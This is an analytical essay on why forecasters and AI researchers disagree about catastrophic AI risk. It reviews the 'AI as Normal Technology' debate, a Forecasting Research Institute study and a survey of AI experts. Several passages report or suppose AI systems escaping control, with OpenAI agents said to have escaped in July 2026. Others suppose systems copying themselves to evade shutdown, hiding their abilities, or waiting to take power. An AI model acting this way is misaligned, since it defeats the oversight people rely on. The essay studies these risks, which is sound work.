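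The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, but argues that more capable systems also need to be aligned. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides computer security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else, but an intelligence agency defending itself against Mossad also checks that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. Alignment is the equivalent check for AI. The analogy applies only if AI becomes that capable and turns against its users, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect either.

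"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that an AI would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage. This is a good answer to the example of the agent that put a bucket over its head, but a poor one to Carlsmith's worry about a system that behaves well until a grab for power is worth the risk. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is also some evidence against the claim that control is easy, even if better security would have prevented it.

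Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, which means acting now so that society can cope with unforeseen developments. They want governments to reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. Such restrictions might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, they would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Spreading AI widely, which they favor, strengthens defenders if the technology is normal, but they admit it could let a superintelligence escape control if it isn't.

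Choosing between these policies seems to require estimating how likely superintelligence is, yet "AI as Normal Technology" argues that such probabilities have no sound basis. The paper calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements resolved the question. The AI Futures Project responds by pointing to March 2020, when some people dismissed the forecast of a coronavirus pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions.

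The asteroid example supports the worried side more than Narayanan and Kapoor intended, because the astronomers didn't treat a 2% chance as zero while they waited for data. The essay does make reducing uncertainty a leading policy goal. The two sides still disagree about how much to do before the uncertainty is gone.

### Where the two groups agree

In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November they published the result in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the groups together, wrote the first draft.

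The joint text defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do, but faster and cheaper. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came within the next decade. They think it probably won't arrive before 2029. They think AI may beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

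They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that today's AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, and that developers should be open about their safety measures. Both groups think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, although only one expects an explosion.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI 2027 authors |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI come about? | Through long interaction with the real world, which limits the pace | Through rapid progress once AI automates AI research |
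| What do high benchmark scores show? | Little about how easily AI could do the job | On some tests, how close AI is to automating AI research |
| When will AI stop failing at simple errands? | Probably much later than ten years from now | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten |
| Is control without alignment enough? | Other forms of control will help to manage the effects of AI | It helps with weaker systems, but will fail as AI becomes superhuman |

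Neither group published a formal list of observations that would prove its view wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor came closer, since they accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. According to a commenter in the discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. That test depends heavily on its wording, because an assistant that handles most errands but occasionally fails badly could be judged to pass or fail.

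The AI 2027 team named no such observation, but their forecast implies one. If AI did all the research at a leading company and progress still didn't accelerate sharply, they would be wrong about its central step. A delay is weaker evidence against them, because they can move their dates, as they have already done. Between the scenario's publication and the joint text, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. In early 2026 they judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

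The two groups agree so much about the next few years that their dispute is harder to settle, because an event they consider equally likely isn't evidence for either view. For instance, both expected that AI still wouldn't be discovering new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem has already made that look too cautious, if mathematics counts as science. The result favours the AI 2027 authors somewhat, because they thought faster progress plausible. But Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI can get past the obstacles outside the lab, and the result doesn't show that it can.

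Self-improvement would be more informative, and by 2026 other writers were treating it as the main question. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the best and wisest pieces on AI he has seen, then asks what happens if it is wrong and AI begins to build its own successors. *AI is not normal technology* is more critical and suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true.

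If strong AGI did arrive soon, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose the long period of adjustment on which much of their confidence rests, though they don't say that catastrophe would follow. Their remaining defence would be to control AI without relying on alignment, in the conditions where their opponents most expect control to fail. They are an imperfect example of people who accept superintelligence and doubt only the danger, because they accept very capable AI but doubt that it could quickly become better than people at acting in the world.

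### Doubt that comes before the question of harm

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call the question of whether AGI will transform society "analytically prior" to whether it will help or harm. The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton disagree about the danger, but both assume that AI will matter enormously. Someone who expects little change need not side with either.

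Fisher and Severini, who work on politics at Georgetown University, call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who don't "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think it is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

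Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit neatly into either camp. They expect AI to be at least as important as the internet, and say that nobody outside Silicon Valley could call them sceptics. But like the strong sceptics, they refuse to describe the world beyond a certain horizon. They say it would have been futile to ask someone in the early Industrial Revolution to predict computers.

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them back. Progress accelerates if innovations grow faster and stagnates if bottlenecks do. They cite a finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which implies that research effort has to double in that time to keep progress steady. This supports the sceptics as long as humans do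 the research. If AI could do it, companies might increase research effort much faster than that.

Fisher and Severini think these questions have no scientific answers and that the transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument. Anyone who claims a transformation is inevitable does carry that burden, but it is lighter for someone who gives it a 20% chance and worries about the consequences. At least some of the questions are also open to evidence, since researchers can measure whether AI speeds up AI research.

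A weak sceptic who forecasts slow growth has a reason to give a low probability of catastrophe this century, and should raise it if growth is faster than expected. A strong sceptic is in Pinker's position, with as much reason to distrust very low probabilities as high ones.

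## Twenty-two forecasters who argued for eight weeks

Some people who think the risk is tiny are more willing than Pinker to put numbers on it. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people and paid them to find out why they disagreed. The method, adversarial collaboration, requires each side to describe the other's view fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change its mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported the results, and an article about the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), followed in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Participants gave separate probabilities for several steps towards catastrophe, which allows a rough check of whether doubt about very capable AI explains the gap between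 the two groups.

### Who took part

The sceptics had all entered the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where they put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The organisers chose people who had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. For the concerned group, the institute wanted people likely to put that chance above 10%. It first asked for recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew about AI.

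So the groups disagreed by design, and we can't tell from the study how common either view is. The sceptics were also atypical, since few people who dismiss AI risk would spend two months reading about it. But if even they mainly doubted superintelligence, that would be good evidence for the claim, because they had time to find other reasons.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read "Most Important Century", a series by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's position and look for cruxes. Between calls, participants argued on a private forum. Rosenberg and colleagues quote them under aliases such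 as Blake, Gus and Kim (sceptics) and Wesley, Yael and Xander (concerned).

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A disaster that killed 99% of people wouldn't count if the survivors rebuilt. Neither would a permanent AI takeover that left a large and prosperous population alive, though Carlsmith would count it if people had lost all power. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that don't cause extinction.

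The strictness explains part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The concerned median was therefore 32 times the sceptical one, compared with well over 100 times on the main question.

### What changed in eight weeks

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
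|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but argument explains little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response to AI risk from policymakers and the public, which had picked up after the release of GPT-4 that March and which they could have read about without joining the project. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that *Homo sapiens* may have been less responsible for the extinction of other human species than they had assumed.

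Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher. Another thought that if events in the next seven years changed their forecast, they would almost certainly raise it, so they multiplied it by ten straight away.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or differed in how they think about the future in general.

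The report found little sign that the two groups misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other group had made. However, the sceptics left out the concerned participants' argument that *survival* requires many things to go right. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group's understanding, though some on both sides still felt misunderstood. The report calls this evidence "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can summarise an argument accurately without taking it seriously.

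### Both groups expected powerful AI

The finding most directly relevant to the claim comes from a survey about long-term outcomes, which a participant suggested. In the survey, "powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic put the chance of someone developing it by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

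If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, dividing by these figures gives the risk once powerful AI exists:

Sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

Concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

The gap is as wide as before. Doubt that AI will reach this level therefore explains none of it.

The figures are medians, and the sceptic with the median forecast for catastrophe may not be the one with the median forecast for powerful AI, so 0.13% may not be any individual's view. The definition of powerful AI also falls well short of superintelligence. A system slightly better than people in 96% of domains would qualify, even if the other 4% included most of the abilities it would need to defeat them.

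Some sceptics also expected people to build powerful AI but not use it much, because it cost too much or because societies decided against it. The sceptics' median probability for this was 20.4%, compared with 4% among the concerned. Excluding those cases as well raises the sceptics' figure only to about 0.17% and the concerned group's to about 24%.

The participants' other answers suggest that the two groups had different kinds of AI in mind. Concerned participants gave a 38% chance that powerful AI would come into wide use and typical well-being would rise above 8 out of 10, from about 5.7 today. The sceptics gave that only 13.5%. They gave 25.5% to a world in which people use powerful AI and typical well-being is between 4 and 8, a range that includes the present level. That world sounds more like Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology than like superintelligence. The concerned group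 was more worried about extinction and also more hopeful about well-being, presumably because its members expected AI to have much larger effects.

The groups also forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world, with as much power over us as we have over other species. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics saying it would never happen. The concerned group's median chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43%, compared with 2% for the sceptics. The highest estimate among the sceptics was below the lowest in the concerned group.

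These answers point to a real dispute about how far and how fast AI will go beyond the 95% level, but they don't show that the dispute is about intelligence. Someone could expect a superintelligence by 2100 and still answer 2450 because they think people will keep it under control until then. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the sceptics' timelines for superintelligence among the questions it still wants to answer.

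Even so, doubt about superintelligence probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two groups. If the sceptics agreed with the concerned group that a superintelligence would bring a 23% risk of catastrophe, their overall risk of 0.12% would imply about a 0.5% chance of superintelligence by 2100. That is hard to reconcile with the 90% chance they gave to AI that beats humans at nearly everything of economic value. If they instead gave superintelligence a 5% chance, their risk once it arrived would be 2.4%, about a tenth of the concerned group's. Doubt about superintelligence would then explain much of the gap, but the sceptics would also be rejecting later steps in the argument.

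The forecasts for different kinds of extinction also suggest that the groups disagreed about those later steps. The median sceptic gave about a 0.03% chance that people would deliberately use AI to wipe out humanity by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 0.5%, roughly 18 times as much. For an AI intentionally causing extinction, the figures were about 0.02% and 12%, and the concerned figure was 800 times the sceptical one. So the groups disagreed far more about whether AI would cause extinction on its own initiative than about whether people would use it to do so. Part of this difference could still reflect doubt about capability, since an AI would have to be more capable to act against everyone's wishes than to act with human help.

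The growth question comes closest to the removal test. If growth exceeded 15% by 2070, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.5%, up from 0.1%, while the concerned median would hardly move, at 26%. Growth that fast would imply extraordinarily capable AI, yet the concerned median would still be 52 times the sceptical one. The test is flawed because the question excluded anything produced by AI that humans didn't control. Stella, a concerned participant, said that growth on those terms would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems, so Stella would have cut their own estimate to 1%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four saw no effect.

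### The next thousand years

The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

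(The rows don't add up because each median can come from a different person.)

Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks over longer periods. It does shrink, but most of the narrowing comes from the wider definition. Under that definition, the ratio between the groups before 2100 is 4.6, compared with 167 for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. Adding the following nine centuries brings it down to 1.3. The sceptics' 7.6% also has little to do with extinction, so the table doesn't show that they expect AI to kill everyone at a later date. Their median forecasts were 4% for people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state, 2.5% for AI doing so without human direction, and 1% for the loss of half the population. The three kinds of extinction together came to less than 0.1%.

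Some of them did think the date mattered a great deal. James said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because superintelligence would need time to arrive, become misaligned and kill everybody.

Many of the sceptics also objected to being seen as unworried. Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Blake, whose final forecast was 0.2%, put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because the label applied to Blake too. Blake also said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". People whose probabilities differ by a factor of more than 100 may therefore differ much less on what governments should do.

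### The sceptics' reasons

At the end of the project, the sceptics named their best arguments. Several said that many separate things would have to go wrong in a short time, and three called this their main disagreement with the other side. They also said that killing everyone is hard, that theories need support from real examples, that nobody has shown AI will want to harm people, and that engineers will probably solve alignment and control. Only one other argument, that 2100 is too soon, was directly about how quickly AI will become capable enough to be dangerous.

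The claim is about that last argument. Gus thought that existing methods match patterns and that superintelligence would need conceptual breakthroughs that might not come by 2100. In follow-up calls, sceptics compared AI with self-driving cars, which handled most of driving long before they could handle all of it. They thought a "long tail" of important tasks might need humans for a long time. They also expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones. Two said they would change their view of AI progress if systems learned from sensory data the way people do.

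Kim doubted that human-level AI would rapidly become far more capable. Kim argued that books had made it easier to produce more books, and computer chips had helped to design better chips, but neither process exploded. Kim also thought AI companies weren't short of researchers, since Google could afford many more and chose not to hire them. Xander answered that good researchers are scarce and take years to train, whereas a company could run many copies of an AI researcher at a small fraction of the cost. Dean replied that the copies would need data centres and chip factories, which take years to build. Dean's point justifies expecting a delay of years, but it doesn't come close to explaining a date like 2450.

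The difficulty of killing everyone is a strong argument under the study's definition. Blake observed that even a virus that killed 99.9% of people would leave survivors. About eight million would remain, well above the study's threshold of one million. Kim added that the more powerful an AI is, the less reason it has to exterminate us. Pascal, from the concerned group, thought an AI able to kill 60% of people would be clever enough to wait until it could kill everyone.

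When Pascal also asked whether it would matter if an AI could wipe out humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources, Flint, a sceptic, agreed that it would. So this objection partly depends on doubt about capability, although it doesn't mention superintelligence. It would weaken if the sceptics became convinced that a vastly more powerful AI was coming.

Their doubts about goals are more independent. Gus thought a superintelligence might want almost anything and could be happy doing pure mathematics forever. Gus put the chance that it would seek our extinction at 15% and suspected that some other sceptics would find that high. Gus's overall forecast of 0.5% therefore implies a chance of at most about 3% that a superintelligence would both arrive by 2100 and succeed if it sought our extinction. Gus resembles Sceptic C, who doubts several steps.

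Eve argued that engineers don't give machines limitless goals. A real paperclip machine would aim to make a lot of paperclips quickly and within a budget, and would gain nothing by seizing the planet, though it might still steal or cheat. Wesley cited a mathematical result that extends power-seeking to agents with bounded goals, and said that the same ordinary reasoning that leads a weaker system to steal could lead a powerful enough one to leave humans with little control. Eve accepted that models take harmful shortcuts but didn't see how this would lead to the end of the world. The two also disagreed on Thorstad's question of how far such an agent would go.

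### Measuring a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of them and an hour on four. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

An event that would astonish someone is still a poor crux if they are almost sure it won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculate the value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their belief about another. Their example is a forecaster called Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it can, her risk estimate will rise to 28%. Her estimate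 if it can't follows from the others:

(20% − 35% × 28%) ÷ 65% ≈ 15.7%

The next step is to measure how far each answer would move her. For an old probability *p* and a new one *q*, the formula is

distance = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With logarithms to base 10, moving from 20% to 28% is a distance of 0.00797, and moving from 20% to 15.7% is a distance of 0.00267. Weighting each by its probability gives

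0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

The most informative question for Alice is whether the catastrophe will happen, which has a value of 0.217 for her. The question about copying and shutdown has 2.08% of that value, which makes it about as good as the concerned group's best questions for 2030.

The logarithms give a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than an ordinary scale would, where it would look trivial next to a move from 15% to 18%. But someone at 0.1% still has little uncertainty to resolve. Knowing the outcome for certain would be worth only 0.0034 to them, about a seventieth of what it would be worth to someone at 25%, so percentages of the maximum are the fairer way to compare the groups.

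A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer to agreement. The value of discrimination measures how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer, and is negative if they expect it to grow. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. This was close to Alice's question. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its quick and longer versions together.

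The pair in the middle of the ranking was Blake, at 0.2%, and Yael, at 22.9%:

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe after a positive finding | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe otherwise | 0.196% | 19.4% |

A positive finding would widen the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 30.3, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Without one, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. The method uses the geometric mean of their odds to combine their two forecasts of a positive finding into one of about 22%. This gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On the logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

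So the best crux closes only about 5% of the gap, mainly because people like Yael become a little less worried when nothing alarming happens. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1% (an appendix gives a smaller rise, to 0.25%), but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of such a finding. Someone so confident can't consistently expect to be much more worried later.

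Some sceptics would move much further than the group average. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, fearing an "AGI virus" that nobody could hunt down, and Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%. In the concerned group, Ume would go from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a misaligned AI with these abilities would be foolish to reveal them, so an AI that showed them openly was probably aligned.

### What would move each side

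The table gives median answers for some of the other questions. For comparison, the starting medians were 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70% | 0.12% | 65% | 25% |
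| AI solves one of a list of famous open mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 0.2% | 33% | 26% |
| AI, unasked, writes software better than itself at writing AI, and deploys it without permission | 2% | 0.21% | 10% | 30% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
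| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |

The top rows suggest that progress in AI may not win the sceptics over. For the median sceptic, the questions about coding, mathematics and forecasting had no value of information. The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems, which at the time included the Riemann hypothesis. The sceptics thought an AI solution to one of these *more* likely than the concerned group did, yet a result like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude would not have changed the typical sceptic's view. Even an AI that forecast better than superforecasters would not have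 changed the view of the median superforecaster in the study much.

The sceptics may already accept capable AI and doubt the later steps, or they may regard these achievements as a long way from superintelligence. The fourth row helps to decide between these explanations because it describes an AI that improves and releases its own successors, which is how many concerned people expect superintelligence to begin. The sceptics thought this very unlikely by 2030, which fits the claim that they mainly doubt superintelligence. But if it happened, their median estimate of the risk would only double, to 0.21%, so they would still be mostly reassured.

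Events in which an AI did harm or sought power moved the sceptics more. They would also learn something from progress in lethal technology, which fits their view that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group cared more about alignment. A theoretical solution would cut its median risk estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' unchanged, since they weren't relying on theory.

Several popular topics mattered to neither side's median member, including faster American economic growth, compulsory testing of AI models and whether AI becomes a partisan issue. The exact rankings are uncertain because each group had only 11 people. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants, only a few of the top questions reliably kept their ranks.

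Answers to hypothetical questions can also change with more thought. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said two escalating disasters caused by AI would put the risk at 37%. After an hour on a near-identical question, the median was 17%, below the group's initial forecast. Presumably some had realised that such disasters would provoke a strong response. The concerned group also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several members lowered them when policymakers began to pay attention. So the sceptics might react more strongly to a real self-improving AI than they predicted.

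Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters and was worth 1.15% of the maximum, while the concerned group's was about alignment researchers and was worth 2.43%. The sceptics gave no weight to alignment researchers changing their minds, and the concerned group gave only a little to superforecasters doing so. Gus explained that alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that if they couldn't convince Gus now, their changing their minds later shouldn't either. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the forecasters were simply deferring to their own side, since someone whose judgement you trust has probably seen evidence that would persuade you too if they change their mind.

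This mutual distrust fits the remaining explanation, that the groups disagree about how to predict anything unusual. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that complicated predictions usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived. Teshi, a concerned participant, said the sceptics assumed success by default, so disaster would require a long chain of failures, whereas Teshi assumed failure by default, so survival would require a long chain of successes. Both sides multiply small probabilities, the sceptics to estimate the chance of disaster and the concerned group to estimate the chance of survival.

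Wesley tried to get past this by asking Blake to imagine that aliens far cleverer than us landed on Earth and wanted a different atmosphere. Would Blake still expect humanity to survive because it always has? If not, the two could go back to arguing about whether AI will be like the aliens. Blake agreed with the framing but couldn't say which half of the question divided them. Elsewhere Blake had said that an AI's means and intentions mattered about equally, and that how humans controlled it mattered at least as much.

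One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relies on long arguments because it is predicting something without precedent, while the sceptics can point to history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a bad sign for this argument. That reply is partly fair, but most of the evidence for superforecasters' accuracy comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and this question had 77 years to run.

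## A survey of 111 AI experts

Most of the sceptics in that exercise were generalist forecasters, and people who work on AI may have other reasons for not being worried. Severin Field, then on a Cambridge research fellowship in AI safety, emailed a survey to 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About one in ten replied. Field published the answers of 111 people in January 2025 as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Nearly a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey.

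### Where the statements came from

Respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, conducted with AI researchers. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used Anthropic's Claude to extract the main objections and replies, and reworded the top nine as statements.

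*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) describes interviews with 97 researchers in February and March 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

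Of the 97 researchers, 73 said at some point that AI with the mental abilities to do every current human job would arrive, though many expected it to take more than 50 years. Fifty-eight said at some point that the first argument was invalid. At least 34 of those 58 also said that such AI would arrive, since only 24 of the 97 never said so. Some expected engineers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or tests to catch the problems before release. Others thought perfect alignment was unnecessary, or that nobody would give an AI an objective that made it resist shutdown.

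### What the experts agreed with

The table gives Field's results for seven of the nine statements.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
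| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The belief that advanced AI is far off was the most popular reason for not worrying, which gives some support to the claim that sceptics mainly doubt superintelligence. But it led the beliefs that AIs will be tools and that we can turn them off by only five to seven percentage points, which doesn't mean much with 111 respondents.

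Doubt about current methods was more widespread, with only 27% thinking those methods could produce AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

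Field's survey included no statement about whether superintelligence is possible. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a definition borrowed from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. That is a higher bar than most definitions set, and it comes fairly close to superintelligence in one area. But people could agree that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" because they think it will never exist, because they expect it in 2090, or because they expect it in 2045 and have more urgent worries. The answers predate the AI results on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and doubts that AGI will ever exist or that it will come soon are probably less common now.

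Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated is also a poor measure of scepticism. If 43% agreed with that statement and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about such risks, at least 20% agreed with both. Those people may think the risk is 5% and that newspapers make it sound like 50%.

### What goes with calling the risk overstated

Field found two clusters of answers. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to believe that AIs will have no goals of their own, we can switch them off, and the risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected self-preservation to emerge, thought future AIs would be more like a species than software, and wanted developers to be cautious.

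Neither label refers to how soon AGI will arrive, but the experts' views on timing are related to their views on risk. The correlation between thinking AGI is too far away and calling the risks overstated is 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that about 11% of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other. People who think AGI is far away are also somewhat more likely to trust that AI can be switched off (0.23) and to think of AIs as tools (0.22).

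Field's paper doesn't report the comparison needed to test the claim. It links calling the risks overstated with the beliefs about tools and off switches, but doesn't give the strength of those correlations, so they could be stronger or weaker than the 0.33 correlation with thinking AGI is far away. It also gives no correlation between calling the risks overstated and doubting that existing methods can produce AGI. People who think existing methods can produce AGI are less likely to think it is far away (−0.31). If doubt about methods led people to call the risks overstated only by making AGI seem distant, the correlation would be about 0.31 × 0.33, or 0.10, which is weak. But that doubt could also affect their view of the risks in other ways.

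On average, academics and safety researchers differ by 1.70 points on whether the risks are overstated. Of the possible reasons, they differ most on whether people could switch off an AI (1.64 points), then on how far away AGI is (1.32) and on current methods (1.17). They differ much less on whether AIs will be tools (0.52) and whether drives for self-preservation will emerge (0.36). So the academics' lower concern seems to go with believing that people could correct a misbehaving AI and doubting that AGI is near.

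People in industry don't fit this pattern. They were the most likely to call the risks overstated, but they were slightly less likely than academics to think AGI is far away and trusted the off switch slightly less. They were more inclined to see AIs as tools. The survey included fewer than 20 of them, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The safety researchers' answers also inflate the correlations. There were only about ten of these researchers, but they gave extreme answers to most questions, and a few such people can make unrelated beliefs look connected. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the difference between them and everyone else accounts for about a third of the 0.33 correlation. Repeating the survey today would be a better test. If experts are calm mainly because they think AGI is far away, the share who call the risks overstated should have fallen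 along with the share who hold that view.

For now, the best evidence on this point comes from two other studies. Gates concluded that expecting AGI is "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about AI risk. Researchers who accepted both of Gates's arguments nearly always expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected at least one.

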